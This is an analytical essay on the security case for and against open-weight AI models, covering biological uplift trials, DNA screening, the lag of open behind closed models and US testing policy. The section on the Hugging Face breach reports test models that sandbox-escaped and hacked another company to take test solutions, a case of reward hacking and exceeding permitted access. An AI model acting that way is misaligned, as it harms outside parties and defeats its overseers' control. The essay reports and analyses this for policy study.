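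A gain of 1.4 times per task could compound over a long project. For example, a novice with an even chance of completing each of ten steps has about a 0.1% chance of completing all ten. If AI makes success at each step 1.4 times as likely, his chance rises to 2.8%, which is 29 times as high. The trial showed no sign of compounding on that scale, since the estimated gain over its three core tasks was 1.3 times, with a similarly wide interval. Still, the per-task figure does not measure the total effect on a real attempt.

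Participants may have lacked manual skills that the models couldn't teach them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to learn by watching. The models also frequently gave wrong advice, as Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found when they reviewed the participants' conversations for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Developers can't easily put manual skill into a chatbot, but they can correct wrong advice by building a better model. Rodriguez and colleagues show that the accuracy of such advice rose between mid-2025 and 2026. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models, so the best available experiment tested models that are now more than a year old.

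Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The participants had four hours of training in how to use AI, and a more practiced user might have got more from it. In other ways the trial was easier than a real attack. The participants did separate and partly simplified tasks, while an attacker would have to carry out the whole project, including obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory without attracting attention.

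The trial used closed models, but the gap between those and open ones may no longer matter much. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, describes tests of several open-weight models. Her team found that their abilities in biology were "quite comparable" to those of the frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. She also says that getting information out of a model is one small step in a long process, with technical, practical and motivational barriers throughout. Nobody has a good way to test the risk across the whole process, so researchers rely on tests of single steps.

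Developers' own assessments can also miss danger that builds up over successive releases. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, rates the model's biological risk as limited because a trial with human participants and an outside evaluation found no gain over a comparable open model. This comparison is sensible for a single release, since an attacker could already download the other model. But if ten successive models each add 10% to the danger of the one before, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, even though the tenth model is 2.6 times as dangerous as the starting point.

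Zuckerberg's claim about compute is also weaker in biology. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes work by Stanford University and the Arc Institute in which specialized AI models helped design complete genomes. Sixteen of these became working viruses, which infect bacteria and are harmless to people. A relatively small model trained on good biological data can do this kind of work. A defender with a thousand times an attacker's computing power might therefore have far less than a thousandfold advantage, and would still need a laboratory and a factory to use what the model designed.

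### Zuckerberg's position and Wroe's charge

In an August 2026 Meta essay, Zuckerberg calls for "additional humility" about biological and chemical risk because there are so few precedents. He suggests that misuse has been rare partly because it is less profitable than hacking. He wants AI companies to keep reducing the biological and chemical risks of their models, but most of his proposals are for governments. He wants them to limit the production and distribution of harmful materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge. He also wants regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration to test and approve new treatments faster.

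His point about money is fair, and it explains why criminals who live on ransoms have not pursued biological weapons. It is less reassuring about people who want to kill for political or religious reasons. According to University of Cambridge research reported by the Irish Times, fighters from Boko Haram, an Islamist insurgent group in West Africa, used several AI tools for tasks that included designing explosives. Explosives take far less skill than a biological weapon, but these fighters already have the motive and are willing to use AI.

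Faster approval would also help less in an emergency than Zuckerberg's emphasis suggests. The large trial of Pfizer's Covid vaccine took about four months. Pfizer then asked for authorization on November 20, 2020, and received it three weeks later. Reform could do more good before an outbreak, by getting broadly useful vaccines and drugs approved and stockpiled.

David Wroe argues in Open Forum that Zuckerberg has exempted biology from his strategy, and that a strategy with an exemption for the most dangerous use "can't be very reliable" for more immediate risks such as hacking. But Zuckerberg's wording doesn't exempt biology. He lists bioterrorism among the threats to which his general rule about defenders' greater resources applies, and he says that giving people scientific capabilities should reduce the risks in the long term.

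Wroe has a point on the substance. Zuckerberg's main protection against hacking is wide access to models, but he names no comparable way for people to use a model to protect themselves from an epidemic. His near-term protections are restrictions on materials and quicker medicine, and both would work just as well without open models. He also warns that restricting what individuals can do with AI leads to centralization, yet he is comfortable restricting what they can buy. Holding both positions is defensible, because far fewer people need dangerous materials than need help with biology, but his plan still relies heavily on controlling access to materials.

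However, Wroe's conclusion about hacking doesn't follow. Universal repair could fail for diseases but succeed for software, which people can patch. Someone who accepts all of this section's claims about biology can still think that open release makes computers safer.

### Would a small attack come first?

Zuckerberg's plan to adjust the strategy if harmful examples emerge works only if the first examples are small. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gives reasons to expect that they will be. Most bioterrorists are ineffective, and in a list of attacks by people outside government, he found a median of zero deaths. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, so an early attack might kill two people instead of one. He expects that governments, which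 are reluctant to prepare for disasters but quick to react to them, would then clamp down long before anyone could wipe out a town.

Alexander concedes the strong counterargument that attempts are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no attempt between the mild stage and the catastrophic one. The chance of this depends on how often people try. If serious attempts happen at random, once every two years on average, and models go from slightly useful to extremely dangerous in one year, there is a 61% chance that no attempt gives a warning during that year. If the change takes three years, the chance falls to 22%.

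He replies that AI will probably make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly. If there were an average of three a year, the chance of a year without any would be only 5%. He adds that damage from AI hacking would alarm governments anyway. Both replies are plausible, but the first is unpleasant to rely on, because the warning would come from more people attempting mass murder. As for the second, a government alarmed by hacking might not act on biological weapons.

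Progress may also come in jumps, as it seemed to in hacking when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times that he expects a similar moment in biology, and possibly a serious incident within a year. An attempted attack serves as a warning about AI only if investigators discover that the attacker used it. If he ran an open model on his own computer, police might never find out unless they seized the machine.

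After a first attack, governments could stop companies from publishing stronger models but couldn't recall the existing ones. Society could probably live with that if the existing models helped attackers only slightly, but if the attack came late, dangerous models would already be in circulation. Waiting for harmful examples is therefore reasonable for models that testing shows are far from dangerous, but it is a poor approach to a model that may already be dangerous. Zuckerberg doesn't say what would count as a harmful example or how many he would wait for.

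Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project or releasing a pathogen by itself.

### Defenses that improve with money

Guerra's team at RAND recommends four layers of defense: limiting access to dangerous information, keeping dangerous materials from people who would misuse them, detecting misuse early, and responding fast enough, with good enough evidence of who was responsible, to deter future attackers. Defenders' wealth helps with all four, and in some a little money protects many people.

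Screening orders for synthetic DNA is the most developed example. Laboratories buy custom DNA from specialized companies, which can check each order against lists of dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists and leaders of DNA companies in asking Congress to require such screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

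On November 5 the White House issued a narrower rule. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and use screening systems that a government agency has tested. New machines that make DNA in a laboratory must block jobs that the screening hasn't cleared. The rule takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money, and a later president can change it.

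Scientists quoted by 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, thought the rule was a real improvement with obvious gaps. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that the responsible agency would get enough money to do the work in time. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rule applies only within the United States. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China and that a single lax supplier can defeat the system for everyone. The worst feature of the biological case is again that one failure can be enough. Even a screening system that catches 99.9% of dangerous orders, which is excellent by most standards, may not be good enough.

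Monitoring wastewater can reveal an outbreak sooner. People with many kinds of infection shed traces of the pathogen into sewage, sometimes before they feel ill, and laboratories can search samples from treatment plants and airports for unfamiliar genetic material that is becoming more common. In the earlier example, where cases doubled every ten days, noticing the outbreak 30 days sooner would mean starting from 125 cases instead of 1,000, and every later case count would be an eighth as large until the disease began to run out of people to infect. Defenders can use their advantage in money and computing power directly here, by sampling more sites and analyzing the samples more thoroughly.

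Better indoor air comes closest to universal hardening. Ventilation, filters and some ultraviolet lamps can remove or disable airborne pathogens, including unidentified ones, and they protect people who have refused a vaccine or never heard of the outbreak. Cities did something similar when they began filtering and chlorinating drinking water, which greatly reduced cholera and typhoid. But the world has many millions of buildings, and a landlord who installs filters pays the whole cost while much of the benefit goes to people his tenants would otherwise have infected. Researchers also have limited evidence of how much these measures reduce disease in ordinary occupied buildings, and clean air doesn't stop diseases from spreading by touch or through food.

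Governments have started to fund AI for this kind of defense. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. The lab is meant to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. By comparison, Operation Warp Speed had more than $10 billion, but the American government provided it only after the pandemic had begun.

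## Does the argument favor open weights over controlled access?

Defenders' greater resources don't by themselves favor open weights, because defenders could use the same people, money and computing power with a model whose developer keeps the weights private, and attackers would then have worse tools. The better case for open weights is that they help defenders whom developers exclude, or whose legitimate work restrictions on closed models block. That case is fairly strong for models no better than those anyone can already download, and much weaker for the most capable model in the world.

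### Giving away part of the lead

In his 2026 essay, Zuckerberg says society must make sure defenders always have more power and resources than bad actors. A superior model is one of those resources. If software maintainers and hospital security teams have a model that criminals can't get, publishing its weights removes that advantage and leaves the defenders to rely on their others. Taken literally, Zuckerberg's rule would mean keeping the best model from the public for as long as defenders could make good use of the lead.

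In the essay that Meta published, Zuckerberg writes about competition among AI companies and says that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable" because people want the most advanced model. He doesn't draw the same conclusion about security. But a two-month lead is also valuable to a team that can search its own code for flaws before attackers have an equally good model, and the team would lose that lead if the company published the weights on the first day.

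An advocate could reply that holding the weights makes defenders so much more effective that they gain more than they lose. In the earlier worked example, this required open release to make defenders more than three times as effective as they would be using the developer's service. Or the advocate could propose giving defenders each model before everyone else. Something like this already happens, mostly for commercial reasons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their best models, and other companies publish the weights of models of similar quality some months later.

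### How far open models trail

*Open-weight models*, by the AI research institute Epoch AI, puts this frontier lag at an average of about three months in October 2025. For the period since January 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on an index that combines many tests of ability. The gap in scores was about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's estimate in September was just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

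A model's general ability may be a poor guide to how well it hacks, so the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, measured hacking separately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that these models were four to seven months behind the frontier in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which it estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to break through. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from a small number of simulations. None of the simulated networks had anyone defending them.

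| Published | What the test measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General ability | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | Short hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |

The bottom row is Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-5.3, the next version of the same model. Z.ai reported much better results, with GLM-5.3 beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws, and a high score on one public test doesn't mean it can carry out a whole attack.

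*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones that developers can't prepare for, and concluded that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If that holds for Epoch's general index, the real lag is closer to seven or eight months than four.

The lag matters less in one respect because open-weight models can be much cheaper to run. AISI's longest attempts on the simulated network cost about $85 each with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, so an attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. DeepSeek got less far on that network, and repetition won't help with a step the model can't do at all. But a cheap model that trails by several months can still be very useful to an attacker for flaws it is able to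 exploit.

### What could defenders do in that time?

AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find out what those models make possible and fix their systems before open models without working safeguards catch up.

Suppose a company uses a new closed model to search a widely used program. Finding and checking the flaws takes 30 days, and the maintainers take 45 days to write and release patches. Organizations that use the program then need 43 days, the median in Verizon's data, to install the patches everywhere. The total is 118 days, or just under four months. A four-month lag would leave almost no margin, while a seven-month lag would leave about three months.

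The invented 45-day figure is probably the weakest part of this example. Most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by late May still had no known patch in November. If maintainers take that long, neither four nor seven months is enough, and paying for more people to write patches would help more than another month's delay.

An open model has since turned published security fixes into exploits, which recently took a restricted model. Firefox's developers work in public, so a fix can appear in the browser's source code before users receive the update. On October 29, 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the open model, had used such fixes to write working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic had reported similar work by Mythos Preview, its restricted model, at about $2,000 per exploit. The tests weren't identical, but they suggest that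 a dangerous skill can reach downloadable models within months. Mozilla can respond by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, and a warning period gives developers time to make changes like this.

AISI doesn't claim that the lag will stay the same. Some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen came in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it says its results don't predict whether open models will make the same jumps. The lag exists only because some companies keep their best weights private. If they all published their best models as soon as they were finished, there would be no lag. That the world has coped with open models that trail by several months is therefore not evidence that it would cope with open release of the best ones.

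### The Hugging Face breach

The most widely cited case for open weights in 2026 began in July, when OpenAI was testing how well two of its closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, could exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, OpenAI reduced their tendency to refuse such work and left out the filters that normally block high-risk requests. The models ran in an isolated environment with no direct access to the internet.

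In a preliminary account published on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said the models had used a great deal of computing power looking for a way onto the internet and found one through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They then inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the solutions to the test. They broke into its systems and took solutions from its production database. OpenAI described this as going to extreme lengths to achieve a narrow testing goal.

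Hugging Face's staff didn't know any of this when they detected the intrusion. Their monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, had flagged a suspicious combination of signals. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the intruder had spent a weekend moving through several internal systems and had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several passwords or similar credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models or datasets.

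The staff had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what had happened. They first tried leading closed models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The records contained real attack commands, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers and finished in hours an analysis that they say would usually take days. Neither the attacker's data nor the credentials it contained left the company.

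Zuckerberg cites the case in his August essay as one where a company relied on open models "to patch vulnerabilities". In its own account, Hugging Face says it used GLM-5.2 to analyze the records but doesn't credit the model with writing patches. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) says the company also used the model to detect the attack, but Hugging Face doesn't name the model behind its monitoring system.

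The case is good evidence that refusals can stop defenders at a bad moment. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it, but adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A developer could also reduce the problem by verifying defenders in advance and lifting some restrictions for them. OpenAI let Hugging Face into such a program, Trusted Access for Cyber, only after the breach. A well-known company with OpenAI's full attention could join within days, but a small firm unknown to OpenAI might wait longer, and even a day's delay is harmful during an attack.

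GLM-5.2 was useful even though it was probably much weaker than the models that had carried out the attack. CAISI, the American government's testing center, judged it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. For this job, having a competent model that would do the work mattered more to a defender than having the best one. That supports having good open models but weakens the case for publishing the strongest one.

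The breach is weak evidence about human attackers who use open models, because no criminal was involved and the attacking models were closed. They ran on the computers of a company with enormous resources, which had itself made them less likely to refuse requests. Hugging Face is also an unusual victim, because it employs AI specialists and had suitable hardware. One reader of its disclosure asked whether organizations without an expensive server were "flapping in the breeze". Another replied that four small machines would be enough, but a small business such as a dentist's office has neither those machines nor anyone who could interpret the results.

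The case doesn't give much support to controlled access either. OpenAI had kept the weights private, and its models still escaped from the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had no wish to harm Hugging Face, so it counts as a good actor under the resource argument, and it had more computing power than almost anyone. Comparing the resources of good and bad actors therefore wouldn't have predicted the attack.

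### Defenders whom controlled access serves badly

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected defenders access to Mythos Preview. Its first participants included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). More than 40 other organizations got access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the participants' methods should spread to "millions of organizations". By that count, nearly everyone who needs protection was outside the program.

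Organizations without access still benefit from the fixes that participants make, so exclusion is less harmful than these numbers suggest. The Linux Foundation was among the first participants, and a fix in Linux reaches many organizations that never applied for access. But none of the participants is likely to examine the software that a town's water utility commissioned in 2009. The utility would have to do that itself, and with an open model it could start today without applying.

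Some defenders can't send their data to a developer. AISI lists private hosting as one benefit of open weights, and another is that a provider can't change or withdraw a model that users have downloaded. A closed developer can promise not to store customers' requests, which solves part of the privacy problem. But the developer then has fewer records to search for signs of misuse, which weakens one of the main reasons for keeping the model on its servers.

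Depending on a developer is also a risk. Pesoli and colleagues argue that defenders can't safely depend on a few companies for "cost, access, auditability, and strategic autonomy". They would combine closed and open models with older security tools. A defender can also lose a closed model suddenly. Ramkumar (2026) mentions in the Wall Street Journal report *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that Anthropic had two versions of Mythos shut down. Whatever the reason for the shutdown, a company that had built its security work around either version would have needed a replacement immediately.

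Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, goes further in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, saying that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated. He says a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Delangue is right about defenses that everyone can copy, such as a patch or a list of the attacker's known addresses. But someone at the hospital still has to apply them, and a crew that has read the list can change its addresses.

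Some people favor open weights mainly because they fear concentrated power. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* warns that restrictions would make it easier for a government to interfere with people's access to information. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares people who own their models to free yeomen and people who rent them from AI companies to serfs. These are serious reasons to want open weights, but they don't depend on defenders being richer than attackers. Someone could accept that open release will cause more fraud and hacking and still think the freedom is worth it, which is more candid than denying the risk.

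### What does one more release add?

Strong Chinese models are already available, so an American company can say that keeping its own model closed would deprive honest users without hindering criminals. Researchers test this claim by estimating marginal risk, which Zhang defines as how much a model adds to the risks already within reach. He gives the example of gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. It scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, but leading open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. OpenAI still concluded in its assessment that the release could add some new biological capabilities.

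One measure of an open release's marginal risk is how much preparation time it takes away from defenders. Suppose defenders get a closed model in June, and a Chinese company will publish an equally capable open one in December. If an American company publishes one in October, defenders have four months to prepare instead of six. If the Chinese model had already come out in September, the American release would take no time away from them. Meta's release of Muse Spark Open in October 2026 was probably close to the second case, since stronger Chinese models had been available for months.

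The same comparison also reduces the benefit to defenders. If a criminal gains nothing from Muse Spark Open because he can download a better Chinese model, a hospital can download that model too, as Hugging Face did. An advocate who counts only the added risk from attackers must also count only the added benefit to defenders.

An American release would help defenders more than attackers in one situation, a ban on American companies using Chinese open models. In the July statement that Anthropic published, Amodei mentions reports that some American officials were considering such a ban. Hospitals and banks would obey it while criminals ignored it, so a good American open model would restore access that only the law-abiding had lost. Amodei opposes the ban, partly because the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

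Releasing a model openly adds risk when it is more capable than the open models already available. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and found it better at hacking than GLM-5.2, making it the best open model they had tested, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It was still far behind the leading American models. Its safeguards didn't block the attacks the institutes requested. Kimi K3 therefore gave people who already had GLM-5.2 some additional hacking capability, and a determined user would have had few refusals to remove first.

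The behavior of Chinese companies can also change. On August 14, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting software flaws. Selected security partners got access first, and open-source maintainers could ask for a scan of their code. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under a license that allows almost any use.

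Two weeks is enough time to test a model, but not to repair much. If patches exist on the first day and owners install them at the rate that Abbasi's data imply, closing half of the remaining cases every 21 days, they will have closed 37% after two weeks. Still, the delay gave defenders a short lead without keeping the weights private permanently, and Z.ai could lengthen it for a more dangerous model.

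### Restricted release and its record

Anthropic started Glasswing in April 2026 because it expected other developers, some of whom might be less careful, to have similar abilities soon, and it wanted to use Mythos Preview for defense in the meantime. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted that the software industry needed time to prepare.

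By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company later decided to shift its support gradually from finding flaws to fixing them. Partners had originally agreed to keep their findings confidential, but according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*, Anthropic allowed them in May to publish, which let outsiders learn from the work.

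The program has a good record of finding flaws but, at least in open-source software, a poor record of getting them fixed. Its effect on attackers is harder to judge, because nobody can observe how many attacks criminals would have carried out with Mythos Preview if Anthropic had published the weights in April. The absence of a disaster therefore doesn't prove that the restriction prevented one. But the slow repairs would have been more dangerous if everyone had been able to use the model to search for the same flaws from the first day, so the backlog is as much an argument for the restriction as a criticism of it.

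OpenAI checks who its customers are before it gives them its least restricted hacking tools. When it announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said it would widen access and loosen the model's cyber safeguards through a program called Daybreak. This kind of program can reach more defenders than Glasswing did, because an organization can apply instead of waiting for an invitation, but it also depends more on the identity checks. An attacker who steals a verified company's login gets the company's privileges, although OpenAI can close the account when it notices.

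Zuckerberg prefers close cooperation with the government to a fixed review period. He proposes that AI companies give the government checkpoints of unfinished models and help from their own engineers, which Meta's essay presents as a way to avoid delaying releases. He worries that holding back American models for even a month could let foreign ones get ahead, but he accepts that a company with a lead of more than a few months might sometimes take longer to reduce new risks.

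How much this would help depends on how good the early versions are. If a checkpoint shared three months before release can already find 80% of the flaws the finished model will find, the government gets three months to work on those. The government gets no head start on the other 20%, which are likely to be the hardest to find and the least familiar to defenders. A model can also improve sharply near the end of training, when developers teach it to use tools, so an early version might give little warning.

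Zuckerberg's proposal would also need a rule that the government report the flaws it finds, which his essay doesn't include. The National Security Agency kept the Windows flaw behind WannaCry secret for years, and during that time its knowledge protected nobody else. Sharing checkpoints wouldn't directly help the many neglected systems either, and those were his reason for opposing restrictions on what individuals can do. Still, Zuckerberg concedes a good deal to the case for controlled access. If it's worth letting government defenders use a model before anyone else, then equal access from the start isn't the safest arrangement.

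### Test first, or wait for harm?

Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, whether open or closed. The tests would cover hacking ability, biological danger and signs that the model itself might behave badly. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He says he has never supported a ban on open weights, and he calls open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He also wants tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, partly because they would make it harder to train powerful models outside the reach of American law.

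Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders, but he leaves the question to testing. That is reasonable, because the evidence varies greatly between kinds of harm. A test of an open model would have to measure what it can do without its refusals, because its developer can't prevent people from removing them. Amodei thinks new training methods might make open models safer, and a test could establish whether they work.

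A model that passes the tests may still be dangerous. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but can't show that it is safe. Users may also find ways to get more out of a model after its release, by fine-tuning it or giving it better tools. The developer of a closed model can respond to such discoveries, but testers have to anticipate them before an open model is released. Amodei also doesn't specify in his statement how dangerous a model would have to be before a government could stop its release, and most of the practical disagreement will be about that threshold.

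His proposal would also suit Anthropic commercially. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* suggests that how a company makes money often predicts its position. This works less well for OpenAI and Google, which sell closed models but still signed the letter in favor of open weights. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that he thinks many of the safety concerns are genuine, even though the companies raising them are commercially vulnerable. If someone independent runs a test, its results don't depend on the motives of whoever proposed it.

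Alexander describes himself as neutral on open weights. He thinks they probably can't last, but he doesn't want to put political effort into banning them now. He expects criminals to use open models for hacking, causing perhaps billions of dollars in damage, and governments to then panic and ban them. He would be shocked if defenders prevented even a small disaster, but he thinks the benefits are large enough that advocates deserve the chance to try. He also relies on closed models staying about six months ahead, which would give their developers time to warn everyone.

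His advice is partly about politics. He thinks people worried about AI would lose a fight over open weights and should save their influence for dangers that give no warning, such as an AI that hides its intentions until it can take over. Someone could agree with this and still think open release is a mistake.

Waiting is also more dangerous when models improve quickly. Suppose a serious attack with an open model leads to a ban, but the law takes a year to pass. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, anyone could by then have downloaded a model as good as the closed ones released five to eight months after the attack, and the ban couldn't recall those copies. Defenders could gradually fix the software that the models can attack, but they have no comparable remedy for a biological weapon, so Alexander's approach is much easier to accept for ransomware than for epidemics.

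### American policy on testing open models

The United States chose a policy that was nearly the reverse of what the irreversibility of open release would suggest. A June 2026 executive order had called for testing advanced models before release, and on August 4 officials told AI companies how this would work. Ramkumar reports that the voluntary testing would cover only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and that open models from American companies would be exempt. Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026) describes the exemption as covering open-weight models in general.

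The framework leaves out open-weight models, for which an early test matters most because nobody can recall the weights once they are published. It also gives a company with a borderline model a small reason to publish the weights, since doing so would avoid the review.

The exemption has a sensible case behind it. Open models trail the best closed ones, so testing a closed model in June gives some idea of what open models will be able to do by the end of the year. Testing every open release would burden small developers and would miss foreign companies that don't cooperate. But this early warning is only useful if somebody acts on it, and it fails if an open developer concentrates on one dangerous skill and catches up faster there. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws. Axios reported that by mid-August the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models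 after all.

The exemption applies to tests before release, and CAISI did evaluate GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. It then stopped publishing, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence but had no permanent leader, and the White House had asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its own offices, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI. While the American center publishes nothing, anyone who wants to know what a new open model can do has to rely on AISI, private groups such as Epoch, and the developers' own reports.
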